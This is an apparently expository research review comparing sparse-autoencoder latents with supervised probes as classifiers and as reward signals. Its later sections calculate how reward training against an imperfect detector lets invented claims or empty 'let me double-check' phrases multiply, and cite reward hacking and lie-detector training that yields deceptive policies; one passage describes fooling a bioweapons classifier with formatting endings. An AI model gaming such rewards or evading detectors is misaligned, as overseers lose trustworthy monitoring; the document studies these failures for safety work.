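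A group is harder to use as a reward than a latent because it has six values instead of one. One group in the GPT-2 SAE responds to days, months, years and seasons. Rewarding its overall strength would reward any of these. Rewarding only weekdays would require labelled examples to find the right combination of the six values. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a group's directions doesn't automatically give interpretable coordinates within it.

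Another approach, used in OrtSAE (2025), penalises decoder directions that are too similar. In the two-feature example, the absorbing latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's, so the penalty would discourage absorption. It may be less effective on real absorbing latents. The latent for "short" has a similarity of only 0.12 with the first-letter probe, and latents for related words might overlap that much without absorbing anything.

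### How far to trust the comparisons

Part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs is that Bussmann and colleagues reported large gains on two other SAEBench tests. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is a woman. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse.

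*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, the standard version of the first test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on the standard version of the second test were essentially uncorrelated with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. The reported gains are therefore weak evidence that Matryoshka latents are closer to real features.

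The audit also tested whether benchmarks can distinguish similar SAEs. It trained four Matryoshka variants, differing only in the number of nested dictionaries, from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On the original SAEBench test of single-latent accuracy, a different variant scored highest for each seed. Rerunning this test on the same SAE with new seeds also changed the score, enough that two single results would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A reported gain of 0.02 from training one SAE per design may therefore be only noise.

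The audit did not cover the absorption score, because that score diagnoses a particular failure instead of general quality. The score's reliability is therefore less well established, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.49 to 0.05. In Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter results, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 5 percentage points for SAEs with 24,576 decoder directions, although they used another model and a different scoring method.

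### Retraining a dictionary

Moving a readout to a wider SAE can change what it detects, even if the design stays the same. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent in a 300-latent SAE that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. The matching latent in a 1,000-latent SAE did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who switched to the larger SAE and kept the label "female words" would introduce a gap without noticing. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a female-names latent without these gaps.

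Bussmann and colleagues cite a broader finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that when the width of an SAE doubled, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

Latents can change even when the width stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents were near one extreme, reappearing in almost every SAE or in almost none. (The benchmark audit cites another study in which only about 30% of latents were shared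 between seeds, so the rate depends heavily on the setting.)

The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings. This weakly suggests that latents for abstract concepts are more likely to be stable. But some abstract concepts are rare, and the rarer latents tended to be unstable. The study also did not test deception or factual error.

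Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same subspace, but retraining divides it into different directions. Little is lost for someone studying the model's representations as a whole, but if a reward is based on one of those latents, the new SAE may have no equivalent.

Reappearance is also only weak evidence that a latent is a reliable readout, because the test for it compares only decoder directions. In the two-feature example, a parent latent with a gap has the same decoder direction as one without, and even the absorbing latent would narrowly pass as a match for the parent. After retraining, the only safe course is to measure the new latent's precision and recall again on labelled examples.

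Dictionaries can be made more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear and built a new SAE from them. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) carry latents from one SAE to the next. They train a Matryoshka SAE and estimate how much each latent in its smallest dictionary affects the model's next-token predictions. They then keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect and freeze those latents' encoder directions while training a new SAE.

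Over seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. Martin-Linares and Ling report that SAEs built around these latents scored better on several SAEBench tests. Freezing the encoder direction helps preserve when a latent fires, but the method relearns the encoder's bias, so the threshold at which the latent fires can still move. The method also selects latents for how much they help prediction, which gives no particular reason to expect a deception latent among the 197.

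A simpler option for a single readout is to save that latent's encoder vector and bias and discard the rest of the dictionary. This works in a ReLU SAE because the latent's value doesn't depend on the other latents. The readout, including its gaps, stays the same as long as the model being read doesn't change.

### Pooling several latents

When a concept has split across several latents, the obvious fix is to pool them. In the benchmark audit, average probe accuracy on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents rose from 0.72 with one latent to 0.85 with five on the original SAEBench datasets, and from 0.76 to 0.80 on a larger collection of 113 datasets.

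Pooling helps much less with absorption. SAEBench already pools a letter's main latents before it computes the score. BatchTopK still scores 0.49 with about three latents per letter combined, which means that roughly half of the first-letter direction came from other latents. Those latents rarely enter the pool because each covers too few words to improve the probe noticeably.

Dalili and Mahdavi's results on word families may show the same limit. They trained a classifier to tell which weekday, colour or other family member was present, using up to six latents and then up to 24. Each latent had to fire on at least half of the family's examples, so a latent tied to one word would usually be excluded. In TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, allowing up to 24 latents instead of six raised accuracy from 66.1% to 84.4% at an L0 of 120. At an L0 of 30, accuracy stayed at 51.6%, probably because no more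 latents met the requirement.

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly recall improves as latents are added. Suppose a general latent catches 60% of a concept's instances, 200 single-word latents have absorbed the other 40%, and the words follow the usual frequency pattern, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Adding the latents for the ten most common words raises recall to 80%. Reaching 95% takes the latents for the 96 most common words, and someone has to find each one. For false claims, the missing latents might concern particular people, court cases or chemical compounds. Many would also fire on true claims, so each addition could lower precision.

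One way to avoid this search is to weight every latent by how far its decoder direction $d_i$ points along the concept's direction $p$:

$$\sum_i f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot p) = (\hat{x} - c)\cdot p$$

Absorption does not affect this sum, because it moves part of the concept's direction from one latent to another without changing the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. But finding $p$ requires labelled examples, and the right-hand side is a linear probe applied to the reconstruction. Anyone who has $p$ can apply it to the original activation instead and avoid the SAE's reconstruction error.

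## Latents and supervised probes compared as classifiers

To compare latents with supervised probes, researchers have used the value of one chosen latent as the score, fitted a k-sparse probe to a few latents, or fitted a probe to all of them. With a single latent, they use labels only to choose the latent and set its threshold. With several, they also use labels to fit the weights, so the result is a supervised probe that takes latents as its inputs. The usual baseline is a dense probe, which is a linear probe on the full original activation.

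### One latent

Synthetic data give the cleanest comparison because every label is correct. On the 16,384-feature data described earlier, the best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these probes averaged 0.974. Overlapping feature directions disturb both readouts, so overlap can't explain most of the latents' shortfall. The probes did have well over a million correctly labelled activations, an advantage that real projects seldom have.

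In language models, the gap depends on the concept. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a dataset for safety testing, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply) to some harmful requests and turned some harmful-looking texts into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in them. They used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks to test detection under changed conditions.

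The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the changed data. The best single latent did much worse and could not separate even the training examples. This was partly because of the text the SAE was trained on. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap, and the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe on the changed data.

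Single latents do better on concepts tied to particular words. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), searches an SAE with about 131,000 latents for the best latent for each of many classification tasks. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, and another recognised places in Italy with 0.989. When the researchers translated the "living room" texts into French, the first latent's AUC fell to 0.64, a drop that an English test set would not have revealed. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages, and found that the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation and did not fire at all on the French one.

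Some properties have no good single latent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a physics model's activations predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no individual latent passed the validation tests for that task. The probe could combine all 256 numbers in the activation. If a property is spread over many directions, no single latent will capture it, however large the dictionary is.

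### A few latents on 113 datasets

The broadest comparison is the main experiment of Kantamneni and colleagues, who collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks included detecting spam, telling whether a headline appeared on a front page and deciding whether one sentence implies another. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last token. For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

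The researchers compared the SAE probes with five methods that used the original activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes were useful even on a minority of tasks, adding them should have raised the average test score.

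With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected this because a dense probe needs little help when data are plentiful. They thought latents would be more useful in harder conditions, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful units has fewer ways to fit noise.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Average effect of using SAE probes |
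|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no improvement |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no improvement |
| Shifted test data | new language, altered names or harder examples, on 8 datasets | worse |

In the tests with label noise and shifted data, the validation set no longer resembled the test set, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. When they repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, without the shifted data, SAE probes again gave no average gain, though they did clearly better on a few datasets. SAE probes improved slightly across eight generations of SAE design, but the trend was not statistically significant.

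Adding many SAE probes could also have hurt the result by giving the procedure more chances to pick a method that did well on the validation data by luck. But the best SAE probe still did worse on average than the best baseline in a direct comparison, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the SAE probes' poor results.

A few latents did not transfer better than a dense probe to shifted data, the test most relevant to their supposed advantage. Latents for the concept itself should transfer better if the probe relies on incidental cues. To find out why they did not, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks and had a language model rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on the third, which needed all eight. These gains were small compared with the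 loss from the shift. The larger problem was that relevant latents, like the one for "living room", stopped responding.

A latent's description can also reveal little about its usefulness. For "living room", the language model ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but on the French texts this latent had an AUC of 0.648, slightly above the 0.640 of the latent for living rooms. The researchers did not find out why. The latent may respond to an accidental property of the test set.

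Smith and colleagues found the same weakness in their study of harmful intent. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but it did worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, where they had expected it to do better. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may learn the relevant concepts badly or not at all, and that it may have equally good latents for incidental cues. Better SAE training might fix the missing or badly learned concepts, and deleting latents might stop a probe from relying on incidental cues. But if harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, a few latents would not be enough even in a perfect SAE.

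### All latents and all tokens

A probe on the SAE's reconstruction can draw on every latent at once. Smith and colleagues compared such probes with dense probes on the original activations. On familiar test data, the reconstruction probes' AUC was about 0.002 lower. On the changed data, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. The reconstruction had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, though the loss barely affected performance on the familiar data.

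An earlier comparison was more favourable to latents. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* from classifiers trained to detect prompts about biological weapons. They gave the classifier all the latents, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, and trained it on prompts written by a language model. With max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the latents matched or slightly beat the original activations on synthetic test sets. On the human prompts, the original activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet, the larger of the two models tested.

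The classifier on latents had its clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or written in codes such as base64. Its AUC there was 0.96, against 0.90 for the classifier on activations. The "living room" latent failed in French, but this classifier could use a whole dictionary of latents, trained mostly on biological text, and some may still fire when others don't. The result covers one topic and one family of synthetic prompts, so it doesn't establish a general advantage across languages.

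Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline had been too weak. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had also max-pooled the original activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate over the prompt. A latent's highest value has a fairly clear meaning, since it tells whether its concept appeared anywhere. A single coordinate usually mixes many concepts, so its highest value may come from something irrelevant. A better baseline learns which tokens to read:

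$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $v$ scores each token for the concept, as in an ordinary linear probe, and the learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight $a_t$. The researchers trained these attention-pooled probes on 60 of their datasets and counted how often an SAE probe beat the baseline.

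| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest values over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain from max-pooling thus came from letting only one side read the whole text. The forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. They conclude that current SAEs offer no consistent advantage for probing, but do not consider their study "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm". They add that even a dictionary of a model's true concepts might offer only a small advantage.

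Weak baselines may not explain every result that favours latents. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that classifiers on latents beat probes on safety-related datasets when the classifiers used the full set of latents and reduced each one to on or off. Their baseline used only the last token, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the disagreement between studies to pooling alone, because the studies also differ in which latents they use, how they train the classifier and where in the model they take activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues reduced latents to on or off in their own pooled comparison, the SAE probes got worse.

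### Two studies from 2026

The best recent result for latents is in detecting AI-written text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on latents from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, using 610,000 labelled documents from the COLING collection. They compared this classifier with Gemma 2 2B itself, fully fine-tuned as a detector. The table gives AUC on text like the training data and on two test sets of unfamiliar text.

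| Classifier | Familiar text | COLING test | RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Latents of the original model | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Latents of the original model, SAE fine-tuned on the task's texts | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| The same, keeping only latents with accurate descriptions | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned model | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.917 |

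The classifiers on the original model's latents did slightly worse on familiar text but much better on the COLING test set. This shows that a supervised classifier on latents can generalise well, but not that the latents were the cause. When Dugan and colleagues used latents from the fine-tuned model (last row), the classifier generalised about as badly as the model itself. Not fine-tuning the language model may therefore matter more than using an SAE. A dense probe on the original model's activations would test this directly, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

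In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study whether translating a word problem into formal logic preserves the problem's meaning. Their verifier, a fine-tuned language model that answers yes or no, has an AUC of 0.961. Its training labels came from a logic solver that checked each translation against a reference, so they were exact for that definition of correctness. They also used supervised probes on sparse features of the verifier's activations to recover information about the errors, an analysis they describe as diagnostic, not causal. The result shows that sparse features can retain such information, but the verifier had already learned to represent it from thousands of labelled examples. Like the text detector result, this is evidence about supervised classifiers built on sparse features, and it does not support using a single latent without further training.

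### How probes learn correlates from their labels

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels, and nothing in its training distinguishes the concept from a correlate. Suppose a probe for false claims can read two things, in an example with invented numbers. One is a noisy signal of falsehood, $s$, which averages $+1$ for false claims and $-1$ for true ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The other is a perfectly clear signal of whether the claim contains a precise date, $c$, which is $+1$ if it does and $-1$ if it doesn't. In the labelled set, half of the claims are false, and the date signal matches the label 90% of the time. If the two signals are otherwise independent, the probe that best predicts the labels computes

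$$2s + \ln\!\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right) c \approx 2s + 2.2c$$

and calls the claim false if the result is positive. It classifies 93% of similar claims correctly, compared with 84% for a probe that uses only $s$. The date makes the probe better by every test on that dataset. On new data where dates have nothing to do with falsehood, the same probe is right only 72% of the time. On claims where the date points the wrong way, such as true claims with precise dates, it is right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

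More examples from the same source won't correct this error, because they would produce the same weight of 2.2. The people who build the dataset can correct it by changing the mix of examples, if they know about the correlate. If equal shares of true and false claims contain dates, the second term becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and dates no longer help the probe classify claims.

The two classes in a probe's training data often differ in more than the intended concept. Smith and colleagues found that all the harmful requests in their early data were instructions and only the harmless collection contained questions, so a question mark was good evidence of harmlessness. In Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. When they ran their logistic-regression probe over millions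 of tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

Someone can exploit such a correlate deliberately. In the biological-weapons data, requests for academic formatting were more common among harmless prompts. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts by adding different endings that asked for things such as an abstract and keywords. Both the classifier on latents and the one on activations then classified nearly all of the 900 new prompts as harmless. Using latents didn't prevent this, because both classifiers' weights came from the same labels.

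Probes can also learn mistakes in the labels. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text, and noticed that some sentences it fired on were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the original label for 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the difference may come from errors by the language models. On the disputed sentences, the single latent matched the new judgements most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression on the activations.

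This is the best evidence that a latent can avoid errors that a probe learns from its labels, but it is weaker than it looks. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole set, so if the latent did better on the disputed quarter, it must have done worse on the rest. A classifier that copied the original labels exactly would score zero on the disputed sentences, while random guessing would score 50%. Part of the latent's lead on those sentences may therefore come from fitting the labels less closely rather than from tracking grammar more accurately.

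Probes can fail in a third way because of superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A linear probe can look accurate on familiar combinations of features because its weights happen to cancel the overlaps that occur there. A new combination has different overlaps, which those weights may not cancel. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested readouts on combinations of features that never occurred together in training and found that SAEs failed on them too, so this weakness is not a reason to prefer either readout.

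### Where the errors come from

Latents and probes can make the same mistake for different reasons, and the remedy differs accordingly.

| | Single latent | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the direction | reconstructing ordinary text with few active units | predicting labels |
| Typical cause of misses | a more specific latent fires instead, or the latent covers only some forms of the concept | the labelled set lacks some forms of the concept |
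| Typical cause of false alarms | features that occur together in ordinary text | anything that goes with the label in the labelled set |
| Effect of wrong labels | may lead someone to choose the wrong latent | changes the weights |
| Main remedy | choose other latents or retrain the dictionary | add, balance or correct examples |

The case for latents rests largely on the first row. An SAE is trained without labels for what is false or harmful, so labelling mistakes can't affect its directions. An annotator who marks every confident claim as true will mislead a probe trained on those labels, but won't change when a latent fires. SAEs are also trained on far more text than any labelled set contains, which may make their latents less sensitive to the quirks of a small dataset.

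This protection weakens when someone uses labelled examples to choose the latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best latent for identifying headlines from the Obama years responded to strings of numbers (AUC 0.78), and the best for recognising questions about causes responded to questions beginning with "Why" (AUC 0.95). Another latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on three different news-topic datasets, apparently because text length predicted the topic. In each case, the search found the correlate that a probe would also have learned. The search can also select latents that match the labels by chance, as the partly random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* illustrate.

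Choosing a latent by its description requires no labels, but it can miss a good classifier. The latent that classified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a person searching the descriptions for Italy would not have found it.

### Parts that a person can inspect and delete

A classifier on latents consists of separate parts, each with a description and a weight, whereas a dense probe is a single direction that a person can't easily read. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree whose three latents respond to dangerous pathogens, methods of turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen alive. A person can judge whether these are sensible grounds for a decision about biological weapons, and can delete an irrelevant part without changing the others.

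The best-known demonstration is SHIFT, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by Marks and colleagues. They started with a classifier that was meant to recognise a person's profession but had learned to use gender, because the two were correlated in its training data. They inspected the latents that influenced the classifier and deleted those concerned with gender, after which the classifier relied much less on gender. The usual remedy is to rebalance the data, which requires examples that break the correlation. Deleting latents only requires someone to recognise that gender is irrelevant, so it is most useful where such examples are hard to obtain.

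Later work supports the idea only in part. Kantamneni and colleagues count SHIFT among the few cases in which SAEs helped with a concrete task, but note that each of these studies examined a single example and that their baselines varied in quality. Their own attempt to delete irrelevant latents produced the small gains described above. Researchers also turned SHIFT into a benchmark called spurious correlation removal, one of the two that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* rejects. Even at the usual setting of ten deleted latents, the score fell during training for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. This fault in the benchmark as a measure of dictionary quality leaves the method without a dependable wider test, but it doesn't refute the original experiment.

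Absorption limits how much information deleting a latent can remove. If a latent for female words does not activate on "Lily", as in the model trained on children's stories, deleting that latent from a classifier would leave the information about gender in the latents for particular names. Finding all of those latents would take the same long search as for words beginning with S.

Deleting a latent can also make a classifier look worse. When Bricken, Marcus and colleagues removed the academic-formatting latent and retrained their classifier, its performance fell on several of the synthetic test sets and stayed the same on the human prompts. The correlation also held in those synthetic sets, so the retrained classifier lost a useful cue there, and a team relying on those scores alone would have put the latent back.

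Probes can also be inspected to some extent. As the punctuation example shows, researchers can run a probe over a large body of ordinary text and see where it responds most strongly. Kantamneni and colleagues could also use a probe to find wrong labels in CoLA, by reading the sentences labelled grammatical that it classified as ungrammatical. They still see two advantages in latents. Descriptions of latents already exist for many public SAEs, and a set of latents can separate several influences on a decision, whereas a probe's strongest examples may show only the most important one. They found both faults through latents before they checked whether a probe would have revealed them.

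Inspecting latents can also help someone who intends to use a dense probe. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found the endings that fooled both classifiers for biological weapons by studying a latent. When they looked for such endings by examining individual coordinates of the activations instead, the attack was far less effective. Smith and colleagues used latents to discover the question-mark problem and other differences in formatting, which they removed from the data before training the probes. They acknowledge that this may have favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned those cues. Its near-perfect AUC on unfamiliar jailbreaks is thus partly a result of using latents to check the data. For sorting a fixed set of examples with reasonably good labels, the evidence favours using latents to look for faults in the dataset and a dense probe to classify.

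## What a reward does with a readout's errors: a calculation

Precision and recall describe a readout on a fixed set of answers, usually ones a model wrote before being trained against that readout. Reinforcement learning changes how often the policy gives each kind of answer, and so how often each kind of error occurs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the question of what a good fit to the data still guarantees once a reward model becomes the target of optimisation, and a short calculation suggests that it guarantees little.

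### Where reward training ends up

Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of an answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ its new probability and $R(y)$ its reward, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises this objective:

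$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

In words, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the objective, so $R(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives the formula. The result is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

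Only differences in reward matter. With $\beta = 0.25$, if one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A smaller $\beta$ lets training move the policy further.

The formula gives only the end point of training. Real training may stop earlier, and it can reinforce only answers that the policy produces. The examples below also assume that the readout always gives the same answer the same score, as it does when it reads a frozen copy of the starting model. All figures in the examples are illustrative.

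### A penalty that misses one kind of answer

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers contain an invented claim, and these answers earn 0.5 more on the task because they look more complete. A readout subtracts 1 whenever it detects an invented claim. It has no false alarms and a recall of 90%, but it always misses the same kind of invention, say court cases, which appear in 2% of all answers. With $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives:

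| Kind of answer (illustrative) | Share before | Net reward | Multiplied by | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented claim | 80% | 0 | 1 | 82.3% |
| Invented claim, flagged | 18% | −0.5 | 0.14 | 2.5% |
| Invented claim, missed | 2% | +0.5 | 7.39 | 15.2% |

(The last column also divides by the total, so that the shares add up to 100%.)

Invented claims still appear in about 17.7% of answers, and the readout's recall has fallen from 90% to about 14%. Someone monitoring only the readout would see flagged answers fall by 86%, while the share of answers with invented claims fell by 11%. The penalty still helps, because without it that share would rise to 65%, but a perfect readout would have reduced it to 3.3%.

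A larger penalty hardly helps. Subtracting 10 instead of 1 would eliminate nearly all flagged answers, but answers with invented claims that the readout missed would still have a net reward of +0.5, and 15.6% of all answers would still contain invented claims.

If the readout still misses 10% of invented claims, but at random each time it scores an answer, no kind of invention reliably escapes the penalty. Every answer with an invented claim earns $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$ on average. After training, about 4.8% of answers still contain one, and recall is still 90%. When misses are random, the behaviour declines whenever recall times the penalty exceeds the reward the behaviour gains, so a recall just above 50% would be enough here.

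The difference grows as $\beta$ falls.

| β | Invented claims after training: same kind always missed | Misses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.25 | 17.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 0.5% |

When the gap is predictable, moderate optimisation helps somewhat, but further optimisation does great harm. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* found a similar dependence in real training. Policies became honest if the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough, but otherwise they could deceive in over 85% of cases.

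### A bonus for something that accompanies the concept

A readout can also supply a bonus for good behaviour. Suppose it adds 1 to the reward when the model checks its own calculation, and that real checking lowers the rest of the reward by 0.5 because it takes effort and leaves less room for the rest of the answer. The readout also fires on some answers that contain "let me double-check" but no check. As before, $\beta$ is 0.25.

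| Kind of answer (illustrative) | Share before | Net reward | Multiplied by | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, detected | 9% | +0.5 | 7.39 | 25.2% |
| Checks, missed | 1% | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05% |
| Only says it checks (false alarm) | 2% | +1 | 54.6 | 41.4% |
| Neither | 88% | 0 | 1 | 33.4% |

Precision falls from 82% to about 38%, while recall rises from 90% to 99.8%. Real checking rises from 10% to 25% of answers, but empty claims to have checked grow much faster. At $\beta = 0.1$, almost all answers make empty claims, and real checking falls to 2.9%, below its initial 10%.

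Precision changes because the real behaviour takes effort. If checking took no effort, detected checks and false alarms would earn the same reward, and precision would stay at 82%. A correlate is therefore most dangerous when it is easier to produce than the concept, as a phrase usually is.

Random false alarms would do much less damage. If the same 2 points fell at random among all answers that contain no checking, each such answer would earn only about 0.02 on average, and precision would rise to 97%.

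### When a correlation breaks down

In both examples the reward is a good guide to what people want until training changes the answers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. In the paper, a reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations a starting policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

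To put the penalty example in these terms, we can define the true reward as what a perfect readout would give, which is −0.5 for every answer with an invented claim. Before training, the correlation between the actual and the true reward is 0.77. After training with $\beta = 0.25$ it is −0.68, because most of the invented claims that remain are ones that get a positive reward. The true reward has still risen slightly, so this does not yet meet the definition of reward hacking. The result at $\beta = 0.1$, where 78.8% of answers contain invented claims, is reward hacking.

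Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid world and four more realistic environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short commutes, which go together in ordinary driving. The trained policy blocked the on-ramps with its cars, so highway traffic moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five environments, the correlation held under the starting policy and broke down under optimisation, and the true reward fell well below its starting level. In one of the five, a language model was trained on a learned model of human preferences, with a larger and more robust reward model standing in for the true reward, and the score from the larger model fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

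The definition allows a proxy to be badly wrong in cases the starting policy rarely reaches, because rare cases hardly affect a correlation. A readout that misses a rare kind of answer can be such a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, which falls as the new policy moves away from the old one, measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence. This divergence grows with the ratio of new to old probability, whereas the KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. In the penalty example, the missed answers became 7.6 times as common, so the ratio is 7.6 and its logarithm is about 2. A $\chi^2$ penalty should therefore do more to stop a rare kind of answer from becoming dominant. In the language-model test, the best $\chi^2$ penalty reached a true reward of 16.9 and the best KL penalty reached 16.8, a difference too small to mean much.

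In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments. Their method still needs an estimate of the correlation, and estimating it for a concept such as falsehood requires correct labels.

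### Too much reward and too little

Misses and false alarms trade places between a penalty and a bonus.

| | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | bad answers escape and can multiply | harmless answers become rarer |
| Bonus | good answers of some kinds become rarer | answers with only the correlate can multiply |

Errors that give an answer too much reward can multiply, while errors that give too little can at most remove the answers that were there to begin with. In the bonus example without false alarms, real checking would reach 42.5% of answers with the misses and 45.1% without them. The loss can still matter, as when a penalty that fires on precise dates makes the policy vaguer, but the readout is not then rewarding a growing amount of bad behaviour.

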